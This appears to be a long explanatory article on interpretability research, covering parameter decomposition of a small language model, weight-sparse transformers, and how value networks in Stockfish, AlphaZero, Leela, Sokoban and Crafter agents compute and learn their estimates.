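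This is a lookup table with one entry per input, although it looks like a simpler explanation. We can see the flaw by switching an unneeded piece back on. For the input (1, 1), R and P together give (7, 5) instead of (4, 4). In the split by column, switching Q back on for the input (1, 0) changes nothing, because x₂ is zero.

### What training asks of the pieces

Training adjusts the pieces to meet four requirements: they must add up to the original weights, few should be needed on any input, the rest must be removable in any combination, and each should be simple. A leftover matrix makes up any difference between the pieces' sum and the original weights, and a penalty keeps that matrix small.

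A second neural network estimates how necessary each piece is at each token, as an importance g between 0 and 1. Training then multiplies the piece by

m = g + (1 − g)r

where r can be anything from 0 to 1. A piece with g = 1 always stays fully on. A piece with g = 0 can be off, on or anywhere in between, and the network's predictions should stay the same in every case.

To keep the number of needed pieces low, training adds a penalty of gᵖ for each piece, where g is the piece's importance, and gradually lowers p from 2 to 0.4. At p = 0.4, two pieces with an importance of 0.5 add a combined penalty of 1.52, while one piece with an importance of 1 adds a penalty of 1. Training therefore ends up favouring a few fully important pieces over many half-important ones.

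A rank-one piece is not necessarily simple, because it can combine two unrelated jobs that never occur together. To discourage this, the method also penalizes a piece that is important at n tokens by about n × log₂(1 + n). A piece needed at 64 tokens gets a penalty of 385, while two pieces needed at 32 tokens each get a combined penalty of 323, so separating the jobs lowers the total. Bushnaq and colleagues are not confident that this is the best penalty.

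### Why the removals are adversarial

Ablating parts one at a time can miss backups, and ablating them in pairs can miss interactions among three. A stricter test is to count parts as unimportant only if removing any combination of them leaves the behaviour unchanged. If either of two parts is enough for a behaviour, at least one must count as important, because removing both would destroy the behaviour. If two parts cancel each other out, both must count as important, because removing only one changes the behaviour, even though removing both does not.

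The decomposed language model has 9,972 pieces in use and needs about 205 of them at a typical token, so the others can be on or off in about 2⁹⁷⁶⁷ ways, too many to try. The 2025 method sampled these combinations at random, but random errors tend to cancel. In the lookup-table example, if R stays fully on for the input (1, 1) and P, Q and −R get random strengths between 0 and 1, the first output averages exactly 4, the right answer, with a typical error of about 1.5. The worst choices of strength give 0 or 8.

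The gap between the typical error and the worst-case error widens with more pieces. If 1,200 unneeded pieces can each move an output by up to 1, half of them up and half down, random strengths produce a typical error of 10. Fully switching on only the upward pieces produces an error of 600.

Adversarial parameter decomposition therefore uses a second optimiser to search for the strengths that cause the most error, repeatedly adjusting them in the direction that increases it. The main training then changes the pieces and importances to reduce that error. Training still includes random removals, with equal weight, partly to keep it from stalling early on.

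An unrestricted search could make even a good decomposition fail, because features in superposition always interfere a little and the search could add up thousands of these harmless disturbances. When evaluating the result, Bushnaq and colleagues therefore require the search to use the same strengths across a batch of 128 texts, so it has to find faults that recur.

Even with this restriction, the decomposition fails under a long enough search, because many combinations of supposedly unneeded pieces still damage the predictions. The KL divergence from the original model's predictions was 0.83 after 20 search steps, 3.8 after 80 and 40 after 320. The search finds bad combinations much more efficiently than random sampling, but it can't prove that none are left, and Bushnaq and colleagues do not know how much robustness is enough.

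### Results on a small language model

The language model has four layers and 67 million parameters, including those for its vocabulary. Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed the 24 matrices inside the layers, which contain about 28 million of these parameters. The 205 pieces needed at a typical token contain at most about 790,000 numbers, less than 3 per cent as many as the matrices.

To see how much of the model's ability those pieces preserve, the researchers compared the model's losses when different pieces were switched on. They also worked out how much of its original training the model had needed to reach each loss.

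| Pieces switched on | Loss | Share of original training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces, without the leftover matrix | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Needed pieces, with the rest at random strengths | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

The differences in loss are small, but late in training even a small improvement takes a lot of computation. With only the needed pieces switched on, the model predicts text about as well as it did after an eighth of its training. A sparse autoencoder with 16 million features scored slightly worse on this measure, at 10 per cent, when it replaced a single layer of GPT-4. Comparisons between such different models are rough.

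Transcoders, which imitate MLPs, are the main alternative to decomposition. Bushnaq and colleagues trained several on the same language model and replaced all four of its MLPs with them at once. When the transcoders were trained to copy each layer's output, as usual, decomposition gave a lower loss for the same number of active units. But decomposition had an advantage because it was trained on the model's final predictions. When the transcoders were trained on those too, some did better than decomposition. The best transcoder with 16 active units per layer raised the loss by about 0.23, compared with 0.42 for decomposition.

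These transcoders worked well only under the conditions they were trained for. When transcoders trained on the original model's activations received activations that earlier transcoders had altered, the loss rose by 2.9 to 3.5. With decomposition, the loss rose by only 0.32 to 0.42 in every version of the test. This suggests that the transcoders had partly learned to compensate for particular errors, while the pieces produced by decomposition were closer to the model's own calculation.

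Decomposition also still used only about 6,500 to 7,000 pieces after the number available increased eightfold. Transcoders used nearly every unit they had, often by splitting one feature into several narrower ones. Judged by how well a language model could pick the odd one out of five texts, the pieces were about as coherent as features from ordinary transcoders, provided that importances below 0.1 were ignored.

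Different runs produce different pieces, however. When Bushnaq and colleagues repeated the decomposition from new random starting points, the closest match for a piece had an average cosine similarity of only 0.28, though this was well above the chance level of 0.01 measured with untrained pieces. The features of ordinary transcoders scored 0.61 to 0.81, but those scores compare single vectors, whereas two rank-one pieces match only if both their input weights and their output vectors match. Bushnaq and colleagues think there may be many equally faithful decompositions. An explanation that depends on one particular piece may therefore not hold in a second run.

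### Computations spread over several attention heads

Researchers usually study attention one head at a time, but a computation can be spread over several. A head scores how strongly one token should attend to another by multiplying a query vector from the first by a key vector from the second. If we write both as sums of pieces, the score becomes a sum over pairs:

score = Σ (activation of query piece) × (activation of key piece) × (overlap of their vectors)

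The overlap depends on the head and on the distance between the two tokens. This sum is exact, so researchers can add or remove one pair at a time and see which tokens the head attends to.

In the model's second layer, one head puts about 60 per cent of its attention on the previous token, and several others also favour recent tokens. The same pair of pieces, one query and one key, accounts for much of this attention in all of these heads. The query piece is important at 96.7 per cent of tokens and the key piece at 99.8 per cent. Removing the query piece sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had favoured them, while removing any other query piece had no visible effect. The heads seem to copy mostly different information from the previous token, but the evidence for this is weak.

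The same query piece also pairs with a key piece for punctuation, line breaks and some connecting words. This pair directs attention to the last boundary in the text, at short range in some heads and at long range in another. A third, more selective pair links verbs such as "is" and "seems" to an earlier "it", mostly in one head, but makes mistakes such as linking a verb to an unrelated "it" in a previous sentence.

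### Tracing one prediction

After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. To find out why, Bushnaq and colleagues kept the pieces fixed and recalculated which ones this prediction needs. Using adversarial removals, they identified 150 pieces. Two paths through these pieces had the strongest effects.

One path starts at "princess", where pieces in the first layer's MLP respond to words about women. Attention in the fourth layer carries this information to "lost". Removing the piece that delivers it changes the model's top prediction to "his". The other path starts at "lost" and runs through the third layer's MLP, where it makes a pronoun more likely after a verb.

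When they left out the adversarial removals, only six pieces remained, and these followed almost exactly the same two paths. With everything else off, those six gave "her" a probability of 0.895, higher than in the full model. But the adversarial search could reduce that probability to less than 0.0005 by switching on pieces outside the six. For the 150 pieces, the same search reduced it only to 0.443.

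The six pieces therefore explain where the answer comes from, but not how the model suppresses other answers. Bushnaq and colleagues think that much published work on circuits has the same fault, because researchers usually test a circuit with everything outside it switched off. A circuit that does a task better than the whole model may have this fault.

They repeated the analysis for "The prince lost", where the model predicts "his". The pieces in the small circuit for this sentence respond to both men and women. When they ran the princess sentence through that circuit, it also predicted "his", which suggests that the model predicts male pronouns unless something indicates a woman.

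They do not claim to understand all 150 pieces. The traced paths show how strongly one piece influences another on this sentence, but not the function that connects them, so nobody could calculate the model's output from the diagram alone.

### Editing the weights by hand

If a piece does what its label suggests, changing it should have a predictable effect. Bushnaq and colleagues chose a piece in the third layer that becomes important at the first character of an emoticon such as ":)". They kept its input weights and replaced its output vector with one that favours the letter "o". The edited model then tended to complete emoticons as surprised faces. The edit had much less effect after colons elsewhere in a text, because the input weights still distinguish emoticons from ordinary punctuation.

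They compared this with LoRA, a common technique that trains a small addition to the weights. With ten training examples, LoRA changed the nearby text less than the hand edit did but disturbed the model more elsewhere. With 947 examples, LoRA did better than the hand edit on both measures. The edit is useful evidence that the piece does what they thought, but they had picked an unusually clear case.

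*Exploration fine tuning with parameter decomposition*, a hackathon project on LessWrong, reports a similar experience with the same pieces. Results improved when its author trained just the one piece whose label mentioned only German.

### How much the pieces interact

Splitting a network into pieces helps most when the pieces have nearly independent effects. In one prompt where the model has to close an angle bracket, the effects of two pieces do not simply add up. The intact model gives the right symbol a probability of 0.547. Removing one piece lowers this to 0.158, removing the other lowers it to 0.243, and removing both lowers it to 0.046. The separate drops total 0.693, but the joint drop is 0.501.

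Most of this interaction comes from measuring the effects as probabilities, which cannot fall below zero. The two effects almost exactly add when measured in log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where the separate drops of 1.86 and 1.32 total 3.19 and the joint drop is 3.22.

This is one pair on one prompt, so it is little evidence about the other pieces. The hardest interactions to describe are probably inside the MLPs, where pieces of the first matrix feed the neurons and pieces of the second use the neurons' output. Many pieces may contribute to the same neuron's total input, so in the worst case every piece could affect what every other piece does.

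Bushnaq and colleagues argue that the worst case is unlikely. If an MLP stores the location of the Eiffel Tower and also does arithmetic with months, training should favor parameters that keep the two calculations from interfering with each other. A few pieces that are active almost everywhere would still interact with most others, and related pieces would interact among themselves, but it might be feasible to describe these interactions. They also suspect that if many pieces interacted, it would be hard to make most of them removable.

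To check this, they calculated a matrix of scores for pairs of pieces that feed the neurons. The score of piece c with piece d is

I(c, d) = (Σᵢ |uᵢc| |uᵢd| / Σᵢ uᵢc²) × (Σₜ |aₜc| |aₜd| / Σₜ aₜc²)

where uᵢc is the weight with which c feeds neuron i, and aₜc is the activation of c at token t, multiplied by its importance there. The first factor measures whether the pieces feed the same neurons, and the second whether they are active at the same tokens. Every piece has a score of 1 with itself.

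For example, suppose c feeds three neurons with weights (2, 1, 0) and d feeds them with weights (0, 1, 3). Each is important at two tokens, one of which they share. At its important tokens, c has an activation of 1 and d has an activation of 2. Then I(c, d) = 1/5 × 2/2 = 0.2, but I(d, c) = 1/10 × 2/8 = 0.025. The scores differ because d has larger weights and activations, so it matters more to c's neurons than c does to d's.

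In the language model, most scores were much smaller than 1. Many of the large ones formed two patterns:

- **Blocks along the diagonal.** Bushnaq and colleagues had sorted the pieces into groups that tend to be important at the same tokens, and pieces within a group often had high scores with one another.
- **Horizontal and vertical stripes.** A small number of pieces had high scores with nearly all the others.

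In Simon's sense, a system is nearly decomposable if interactions are strong within groups and weak between them, and the blocks resemble that. But the blocks are partly a product of the method, because it groups pieces by when they are important, and activity at the same token also raises the score. The stripes may be a harder problem. In a LessWrong post with the same title as the paper, *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, the researchers acknowledge that the method would have trouble separating circuits that are all active at every token.

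The second layer is an exception. Its MLP has particularly many interactions, and only 848 of its pieces are in use, compared with 1,943 to 3,709 in the other layers. Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that their decomposition of this layer is "somewhat pathological". The attention examples above come from the same layer, although ablating the query piece independently supports at least one of them.

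They call this "a very preliminary investigation" and the score a crude measure, partly because it does not show whether an interaction affects the model's output. The score also differs from the interaction defined earlier, which compares the joint effect of two parts with their separate effects. Two pieces that feed the same neuron can have a high score even if the neuron stays in a range where its response is almost linear, so that their effects add. The results make it more plausible that researchers could describe the interactions, but nobody has yet used them to work out how an MLP in this model calculates its output.

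### Training with mostly zero weights

Researchers can train a network to be less tangled instead of untangling it after training. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) describes the OpenAI models behind the quotation-mark example in the first section. After each training step, the researchers set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand remains, so each neuron has few connections.

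Researchers tested sparse language models on 20 simple choices in Python code, such as which bracket or quotation mark comes next. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that still performed well when everything outside it was fixed at its average activation. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with the same overall loss. The circuit for quotation marks has only nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, another records whether it is single or double, and an attention head copies the type to the end of the string.

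The best evidence that the researchers understood a circuit comes from the one that determines whether to close a list with one bracket or two. The circuit averages a signal for opening brackets over all the earlier text, then compares the average with a threshold. This suggests that it could fail when longer text dilutes the average. If the threshold were 0.15, two opening brackets in ten tokens would give an average of 0.2 and pass, but two in twenty tokens would give 0.1 and fail.

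Gao and colleagues found that long lists did make the full model leave out the second bracket. Dense models of similar ability also failed on long lists. An unmatched bracket in an earlier comment made the full model add a bracket it did not need. Correctly predicting behavior on new inputs is a harder test of the circuit than reproducing the examples used to find it. For this circuit at least, the result also partly answers the worry that testing circuits with everything else switched off is misleading.

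The main drawback of the sparse models is that they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of the same ability. Gao and colleagues think such models are unlikely ever to match frontier models. Widening a model while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed made it both more capable and easier to interpret, but they had difficulty going beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights without losing interpretability. On more complex tasks, the parts of the circuits also still served several functions.

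They tried to connect the two kinds of model by training a sparse one alongside a dense one, with learned translations between their activations. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to use the other type. A similar test on line endings had a weaker effect. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim found that their rules for single weights worked much better in sparse models. They likewise see sparse models as useful for developing methods until researchers find an interpretable way to divide the weights of dense ones.

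### The distance to large models

Neither approach has come close to the scale of current frontier models. The fully decomposed model has 67 million parameters, while the Qwen model in which Tigges and colleagues studied neurons has 35 billion, over 500 times as many. Decomposition also requires a large additional network to estimate the importance of the pieces. Going by its published dimensions, this network has about 540 million parameters, eight times as many as the language model. Using parameters multiplied by training tokens as a rough measure, training this network alone took about twice as much computation as training the language model.

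In May 2026, the method's developers announced it in a post that calls the approach "more-or-less ready to be applied at scale" (narrated by the podcast LessWrong (Curated & Popular), 2026). Two months later, Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026), the second of whom had also worked on the earlier paper, were more cautious. Their paper, *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, describes decomposing large models as risky because it takes so much computation.

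Vigouroux and Sharkey reduce the computation needed by decomposing only what a model uses for chosen inputs. They leave everything else in one large piece that they do not try to interpret. In a four-layer model, they extracted the part that processes CSS, the language for styling web pages, using about 7 per cent of the computation the full decomposition took. In a twelve-layer model, they removed and rewired memorised sequences with negligible effects on other inputs.

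Gao and colleagues similarly suggest reducing the work of sparse training by matching a frontier model only on an important narrow task, such as deception or refusing requests. More generally, they hope to build a series of interpretable models up to the level of GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. Narrow methods could make it practical to study a known concern in a much larger model. But somebody has to choose the inputs in advance, so behaviour that nobody thought to look for would remain unexplained.

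## How a network computes the value of a situation

Most of the networks described so far predict text. A value network outputs a single number that estimates how much reward lies ahead in a given situation. Game-playing programs use these numbers to compare moves, and reward models similarly score answers during the training of a language model. A predicted word can be checked against the word that follows, but a value sums up a long future, so it is harder to tell whether the value is right or what it depends on.

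### Learning from the next estimate

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent takes actions in some environment and receives rewards, which are numbers, for some of the results. Its rule for choosing actions is its policy. The value function gives the total reward the agent can expect from a situation s if it keeps following that policy:

V(s) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …]

Here r₁ is the next reward, r₂ is the one after that, and E is the average over everything that might happen. The discount γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. If γ is 0.9, a reward of 1 on the third step adds 0.81 to the value. Value also depends on the policy, since a winning chess position is worth little to a player who will play it badly.

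An agent cannot play out every possible future, so it usually learns from its own estimate one step later. Gozlan and Goldman (2026), in *SPOTting the Future*, give the standard formula for the temporal-difference error:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Suppose the agent values its present situation at 5, acts, gets a reward of 1 and arrives in a situation it values at 6. With a discount of 0.9, the target for the first estimate is 1 + 0.9 × 6 = 6.4, so the error is 1.4. The agent moves its estimate only part of the way to the target, because the target is partly a guess. With a learning rate of 0.01, the estimate rises by 0.014, to 5.014.

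If the agent keeps its estimates in a table with one entry per situation, updating one entry leaves the others unchanged, and a programmer could list the experiences that changed each entry. But chess has far too many positions for a table, and a table has no useful estimate for a position the agent has never encountered. A network can estimate the value of new positions because it uses the same parameters for every position, but this also means that changing one estimate usually changes others too.

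### How one update changes other values

A network with one neuron and three parameters is enough to show this:

V = u × ReLU(ax₁ + bx₂)

Situation A has the inputs (1, 0) and situation B has the inputs (0, 1). As long as a and b are positive, the value of A is u × a and the value of B is u × b. Only the output weight u affects both values.

Now suppose the agent is in A and finds the same error of 1.4. Training changes each parameter by the product of the learning rate, the error and the rate at which A's value changes with that parameter. If a = 2, b = 3 and u = 2.5, then u rises by 0.01 × 1.4 × 2 = 0.028. B's value rises from 7.5 to 7.584, although the agent has learned nothing about B.

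| Parameters before the update | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|
| Table, no shared parameters | 5 → 5.014 | 7.5 → 7.5 |
| a = 2, b = 3, u = 2.5 | 5 → 5.144 | 7.5 → 7.584 |
| a = 1, b = 1.5, u = 5 | 5 → 5.365 | 7.5 → 7.521 |

The two networks in the table are rescaled copies of each other, so their values are identical, but the same experience changes B four times as much in one as in the other. All of a network's present values together are therefore not enough to predict what it will learn next.

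For small steps in any network, the change in B's value is approximately

learning rate × δ × K(A, B)

where K(A, B) is the sum, over all parameters, of the rate at which A's value changes with the parameter times the rate at which B's does. This quantity is the neural tangent kernel. It is 6 in the first network above and 1.5 in the second. *Adaptive Q-Aid for Conditional Supervised Learning in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) derives the same relation for the values of actions, and warns that one update can change the value of an unrelated example significantly. A large kernel does not mean that two situations deserve similar values. As *Learning Dynamics and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains, it measures only how far an update to one affects the other.

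When training changes a network's value estimate for one position, its estimates for similar positions change too. This lets the network apply a lesson from one position to others like it, but it can also make training unstable, because raising one estimate may also raise the estimate used as its target. *Towards Characterizing Divergence in Deep Q-Learning* (2019) identifies this generalization as one of the root causes of divergence, in which estimates keep growing instead of settling.

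### Why nobody can trace a value to its experiences

Suppose a third situation, C, leads to B. After the update in A, the target for C is higher by 0.9 × 0.084, or about 0.076. The next time the agent goes from C to B, it will adjust the shared parameters to move C's value towards this higher target, which will also change the values of other situations. Part of C's value then comes from an event in A, even though the agent may never have reached A from C.

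The policy also changes during training, which changes the futures that the values are supposed to predict. *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect of Value* (2024) uses "churn" to mean unexpected changes in a network's outputs for situations outside the current batch of training examples, and describes how churn in the values and churn in the policy each lead to more of the other.

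These side effects can be small on average. *Evolution of Q Values for Deep Q Learning in Stable Baselines* (2020) tracked the value of one action in a small problem. When the example was in the training batch, the value moved in the right direction by an average of 0.07 or 0.10, depending on the sign of the error. When it was not, the average change was −0.0003. Increases and decreases largely cancel in this average, so it does not show how large the individual changes were. Large errors also moved the value no further than small ones, so anyone tracing the value could not use the size of the error to identify which experiences influenced it most.

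A programmer could still log every change to a value during training, and the changes would add up to its final amount. But each change depends on the parameters at that moment, which depend on all the earlier experiences, so the log would not show what the value would have been without a particular experience. To find out, the programmer would have to retrain without that experience, and the new agent might act differently and have different experiences from then on. Gozlan and Goldman add that methods for scoring the influence of training data take a lot of computation and do not explain individual decisions.

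### From named terms to a network in Stockfish

In chess, we can directly compare a value that people designed with one that a network learned. Stockfish, a chess program stronger than any human, searches through possible continuations and assigns a value to the positions it reaches. For years it calculated this value from concepts that experts had written by hand. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) lists the main terms in Stockfish 8, including material, mobility, king safety, threats, passed pawns and space.

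If a position scored +1.2 pawns for material, −0.5 for king safety and +0.2 for mobility, the total would be +0.9. A reader could see that the exposed king lowered the score by half a pawn, and a programmer could switch that term off to see how the program played without it. The evaluation did include interactions. The material term depended partly on the position, and the terms changed as the game moved towards its end, but somebody had written the code for these interactions for a stated purpose.

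In August 2020 Stockfish's developers added a learned alternative to its handwritten evaluation, called NNUE, for "efficiently updatable neural network". According to Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE evaluation*, the network took in basic facts about the board and learned from evaluations of millions of positions that a program had searched to a moderate depth. In a test of 60,000 games it was about 93 rating points stronger than the handwritten evaluation, taking 63 per cent of the available points.

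The developers kept the old handwritten evaluation for five more releases, hoping to get ideas from it for new network inputs or search improvements. Stockfish's *Remove classical evaluation* reports that this never happened. By then the program used the old evaluation only in positions where a large material advantage had nearly decided the game. Removing it cut the code by about a quarter and lowered the program's rating by roughly 2 points. Stockfish 16.1 was the first release with a fully neural evaluation.

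In the forum thread *Stockfish removes classical evaluation*, one user objected that the old evaluation used a dozen or so factors that matched human thinking and could be switched on and off, whereas the network was a black box with thousands of unknown factors and weights. The user was right that something was lost, because although the weights are public, nobody has a list of named terms that add up to the network's value. Stockfish's developers accepted this loss to make the engine play better.

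Developers still choose some of the concepts that the network receives as inputs. Stockfish 18 added inputs for threatened pieces, and Stockfish 19 dropped some of these as redundant and added inputs for pairs of pawns. Training determines how much these inputs matter and in what combinations. The values used for training are also further removed from any game. For version 19, a network from another program, Leela Chess Zero, rescored hundreds of billions of positions, so tracing one of Stockfish's values to its origin would first require tracing Leela's.

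### Human concepts in AlphaZero's values

The handwritten terms proved useful for studying the networks that replaced them. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess entirely by playing against itself. Its network has 20 blocks of layers and two outputs. The value head predicts the result of the game, and the policy head gives each possible move a probability. A separate search uses both outputs. McGrath and his colleagues, who included the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, studied the network without the search.

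Researchers trained linear probes to predict the terms of Stockfish 8's evaluation function, and 116 more specific concepts, from a chess network's activations on positions from human games. They measured success by r², the share of the variation in a concept that a probe accounts for. For Stockfish's total score, r² after the tenth block was very low early in training but above 0.75 once the network had trained for 64,000 steps. Some concepts, such as threats, were easiest to predict from early blocks and much harder to predict from later ones. The network may use that information partway through its calculation and then discard it, or it may store the information in a form that a linear probe cannot read.

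McGrath and colleagues then tried to rebuild the value head's output from the concepts themselves:

v ≈ tanh(w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + b)

Each c is the amount of one concept in the position, and tanh maps the total into the range from −1 to 1. When the formula contained only differences in the number of each piece, its weights approached the piece values that beginners learn. When it contained six broader concepts, material began to matter after about 16,000 training steps, and king safety, threats and mobility after about 32,000.

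This is good evidence that AlphaZero's values agree with much of what people know about chess, but it does not show that the network calculates those values as a sum of human concepts. A probe may pick up something that merely accompanies a concept. The quarter of the variation in Stockfish's score that the probe missed is where one would look for ideas that AlphaZero had learned and people had not. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) later searched AlphaZero for such ideas and taught some to grandmasters.

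In 12 of the probe's most extreme errors, it predicted a much better score for White than Stockfish gave, and in all 12 White could take the black queen. Stockfish's evaluation can ignore a capture that is about to happen because its search follows exchanges of pieces to their end, but AlphaZero's search may stop halfway through an exchange, so its network has to account for the capture.

McGrath and colleagues considered testing concepts by intervention but saw two obstacles. Changing one concept in a chess position can change others, because the concepts are entangled. For example, if a queen is shielding its king, moving the queen out of danger exposes the king to check. Changing the activations directly avoids that problem but may put the network into a state that no real position produces, making the output of the later layers meaningless.

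### Look-ahead without a search

AlphaZero's activations also showed whether the opponent was threatening checkmate, so the network must take into account at least one future move before any search begins. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) looked for signs that Leela Chess Zero looks further ahead. Leela follows AlphaZero's design but uses a transformer that treats each of the 64 squares like a word. They chose about 22,500 puzzles that Leela's network solved and a weaker network did not. Each puzzle had only one winning line, which was at least three moves long and began with the player's move, the opponent's reply and the player's next move.

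For each puzzle they made a slightly altered position in which the winning move worked less well, then patched its activations into the original one square at a time. In layer 10, patching the square where the *third* move would land lowered the log-odds of the right first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50 per cent to 13. Apart from the first move's destination and the altered square, the most influential other square lowered the log-odds by only 0.55 on average.

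One attention head in layer 12 seems to carry this information back from the third move's destination to the first's. Zeroing the connection between those two squares lowered the log-odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles, and generally lowered them more than zeroing the head's other 4,095 connections together. A probe also identified the third move with 92 per cent accuracy. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) later found information about positions up to seven moves ahead, and signs that the network considers several lines of play, though this varied greatly with the position.

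Look-ahead does not determine which move the network plays. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, fed the activations of Leela's intermediate layers straight to its policy head to see which move each layer's activations would produce. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which an intermediate layer produced the right move but the final output did not. These puzzles showed much the same signs of look-ahead as solved puzzles, though somewhat weaker. Most of the right moves involved a sacrifice, and in 68.3 per cent of the puzzles the network played a quiet move instead.

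The value head usually did better. In 97.0 per cent of these puzzles, it gave a higher chance of winning to the position after the correct move than to the position after the policy's move. The comparison favours the value head because it evaluates positions one move later, when less lookahead is needed. Still, two outputs of the same network can rank moves differently, so an explanation of one does not necessarily apply to the other.

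Sandmann and colleagues attribute the failures to a preference for safe play in the late layers. Pushing the activations of layer 13 away from concern about the opponent's threats recovered the solutions to 71.7 per cent of the failed puzzles. On a general set of puzzles, however, the same change also let the network solve about a third of those that no layer had solved before. The change may therefore make the network more aggressive in general, besides uncovering answers that the late layers had suppressed.

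### Plans in a Sokoban network

Researchers have come closer to a full mechanism in a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and can get permanently stuck after one wrong push. The network, which nobody programmed to plan, keeps a grid of activations that matches the board and updates it several times before each move.

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained probes to predict, for each square, the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. The predictions formed routes from boxes to targets. These routes grew from both ends and improved when the agent had extra time before moving. The researchers then added the probes' vectors to the activations to make the agent move, or push a box, along a longer route than it normally would. In the last layer, this worked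 in 98.8 per cent of attempts for the agent's own route, compared with 27.8 per cent for random vectors, and in 80.6 per cent for a box's route, compared with 4.1 per cent for random vectors.

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found the plans without probes in a network of the same design. The network's activations form 96 grids, called channels, and in many of them a high activation on a square means a box or the agent will later leave that square in a particular direction. Small tables of weights extend each path square by square, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. When a path runs into a wall, a negative signal travels back along it and erases the last few steps, so another path can replace it.

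Erasing what the 59 path channels had stored from earlier steps cut the share of solved levels by 57.6 per cent, compared with 10.5 per cent for the other 37 channels. As Taufeeque and colleagues predicted from the mechanism, multiplying the path-extending weights by 1.4 let the agent solve a level on a 40 × 40 board, although it had trained only on 10 × 10 boards. But they could not label 21 of the channels, and they mainly explain how the network chooses a move. The final layer also feeds an estimate of value, and knowing the plan does not by itself explain how the network turns the plan into that estimate.

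This kind of planning may depend on a network having enough steps of computation. Ghugare, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Role of Computation in Reinforcement Learning* that networks that repeated the same layer several times handled unfamiliar, distant goals better than ordinary networks with up to five times as many parameters.

### The Crafter experiments

Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026) studied the value estimate itself in *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*. Their agent plays Crafter, a simple two-dimensional version of the video game Minecraft. The agent gathers materials, makes tools, and needs food, water and sleep to stay healthy. It gets a reward of 1 the first time it completes each of 22 achievements, with mining a diamond among the hardest. It also gains 0.1 for each point of health it recovers and loses 0.1 for each point it loses.

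One part of the network chooses actions and another, the critic, estimates value. Naderi and colleagues tested the critic after 10 billion steps of play. Their settings imply about 4.9 million updates by then, each based on an average across 8,192 steps of experience, so explaining a value by its training history was not feasible. They used counterfactual tests instead, removing a single tool or object from a situation, which was possible because Crafter represents each situation as a list of symbols.

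Each test relied on a rule of the game. For example, an agent can mine a diamond only with an iron pickaxe, so a situation with both should have a higher value than one with only the diamond, only the pickaxe or neither. The researchers took the moment just before the agent first mined a diamond in each of 3,483 episodes, and made three altered versions by removing the diamond, the pickaxe or both. The situation with both had the highest value in 3,330 cases, or 95.61 per cent, compared with the 25 per cent expected from picking one of the four at random.

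| Rule tested | Cases that fitted the rule |
|---|---|
| A diamond needs an iron pickaxe | 95.61% |
| Iron needs a stone pickaxe | 87.67% |
| A ripe plant is worth more than an unripe one | 99.31% |
| Water matters most when health and water are both low | 82.25% |
| Food matters most when health and food are both low | 83.24% |

The critic's values also started high in each episode and fell towards zero, which makes sense because each achievement is rewarded only once. But the agent has no memory, so its network has to infer from the current situation how much the agent has already done. Naderi and colleagues suspected that the network used the inventory, the list of materials and tools the agent is carrying. Adding wood, a wood pickaxe, stone and a stone pickaxe to an empty inventory generally lowered the value. They also swapped the inventories of an early and a late situation from the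 same episode. In 89.06 per cent of 10,000 episodes, the late inventory gave the lower value in both the early and the late surroundings.

This is a reasonable rule of thumb, since an agent with an iron pickaxe has probably collected most of its rewards, but it can mislead. Collecting stone requires a wood pickaxe, and the trained agent collects stone in practically every episode. Yet the critic typically gives a lower value to a situation with stone and a wood pickaxe than to one with stone and no pickaxe, because the extra tool makes the episode look further advanced. If we judged the network only by the expected order, it would seem not to have learned that stone requires a wood pickaxe, a rule the agent follows all the time.

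### Why the agent walked into lava

The agent ended the game by walking into lava in 69.0 per cent of the 10,000 episodes. It did this more often when it had collected a diamond (78.0 per cent) than when it had not (64.2 per cent). It was low on food, water or energy just before entering the lava in 99.2 per cent of cases, though in more than half it still had full health.

The rewards explain much of this. A starving agent loses 0.1 of reward for every point of health, or 0.9 from full health, whereas lava ends the episode without a penalty. Even an agent that recovers loses a little reward overall, because the discount makes the later gain count for less than the earlier loss. With the discount factor of 0.99 used here, losing a point and regaining it ten steps later is worth about −0.01.

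The critic's estimate then affects what the agent learns to do. If the critic gives a situation a value of −0.2 and the agent walks into lava, the agent gets no reward and the episode ends, so the temporal-difference error is 0 + 0 − (−0.2) = +0.2. Because the outcome was better than the critic predicted, training makes the action more likely. The value was negative just before lava in 71.84 per cent of cases. A negative value means only that the critic predicts more penalties than rewards, although Naderi and colleagues call such situations "depressed".

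The remaining 28 per cent must have another cause, perhaps accidents or errors in the estimates. The agent often chose lava when it still had a diamond to find, so it had not simply run out of things to gain.

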